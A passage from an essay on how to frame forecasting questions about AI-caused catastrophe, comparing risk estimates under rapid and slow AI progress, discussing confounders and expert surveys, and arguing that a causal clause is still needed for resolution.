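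The chance of rivalry stays at 50 percent whatever anyone does to AI. The result is therefore 0.5 × 15 + 0.5 × 5, or 10 percent, whether progress is rapid or slow, and the difference is correctly zero.

The formula gives the right answer only if z includes everything that affects both the speed of AI and the risk. Ten such factors, each present or absent, have 2¹⁰, or 1,024, combinations. Astral Codex Ten points out that asking people to forecast so many would be crazy, while asking an AI would only cost more. At least one company already tries something similar, though nobody has studied how well it works. Researchers at the Forecasting Research Institute are testing AI forecasters on the strategy game Freeciv, where they can reload a saved game, change exactly one thing and see what happens.

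A forecaster also shouldn't correct for the consequences of rapid progress. The experts in Wave 9 gave a 50 percent chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. If rapid progress leads to such restrictions and they prevent a disaster, that is part of the effect of rapid progress. A forecaster should still correct for rivalry, because it existed before the rapid progress.

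Scenarios can also differ by something a government can choose. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* reports 272 experts' judgments on 24 kinds of AI risk. They gave 18 of the 24 at least a 10 percent chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 if organizations and governments added no new safeguards. With cost-effective safeguards, only five stayed above 10 percent. "Catastrophic" covers much milder outcomes here than in Wave 9, including $100 billion in damage or the collapse of privacy. The risks also overlap, and GlobeNewswire's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026) reports the researchers' warning against combining them into one figure.

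The biological study made a similar comparison. The median expert put the annual risk at 1.25 percent if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus. The estimate fell to 0.4 percent if AI companies also prevented users from getting around their models' safety rules and the law required sellers of synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders.

These forecasts are closer to what a government needs, but they can have the same problem. Governments that adopt strict safeguards may be more competent in general or have just had a bad scare. An expert who pictures such a government will attribute the effects of these other differences to the safeguards. It would help to tell experts to assume that everything else stays as they currently expect until the safeguards take effect.

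### When a causal clause is still necessary

A comparison of scenarios can replace a causal clause when the goal is to estimate how much risk AI adds rather than to explain a particular disaster. It works best for the gradual harms that Kasirzadeh describes, where no single act by an AI system is decisive. It also removes the need to decide which event was the real cause when a catastrophe is overdetermined. If a nuclear war would have killed everyone anyway, an AI attack on the same day adds nothing to the total risk.

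Courts can't use the method this way, because they deal with one disaster and particular defendants. In Wave 9 the attributable fraction for a catastrophe from any cause was about 53 percent, but this is an average over every kind of catastrophe, and a court would know which kind had happened. If an asteroid struck the rapid world, the figure wouldn't mean that rapid AI progress was more likely than not to be responsible. Even for a plague that clearly involved AI, the fraction wouldn't show which company's system had helped, or whether that company had been careless.

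The method also can't settle a forecast. At most one of the two worlds will exist, so at least one of the two forecasts will never be scored, and if progress is moderate, neither will be. Suppose that AI progresses rapidly and a tenth of humanity dies in 2070. A question about a catastrophe from any cause would resolve yes, but that wouldn't show whether the same thing would have happened with slow progress, so someone would still have to investigate what the AI did.

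The draft question should therefore keep its causal clause. Forecasters could also estimate the chance that the population will fall below 1 million for any reason, first assuming that superhuman AI exists by 2050 and then assuming that nobody builds it before 2100. If someone answers 5 percent to the draft question but gives the same estimate under both assumptions, either they expect superhuman AI to prevent about as much destruction as it causes, or they have made a mistake.
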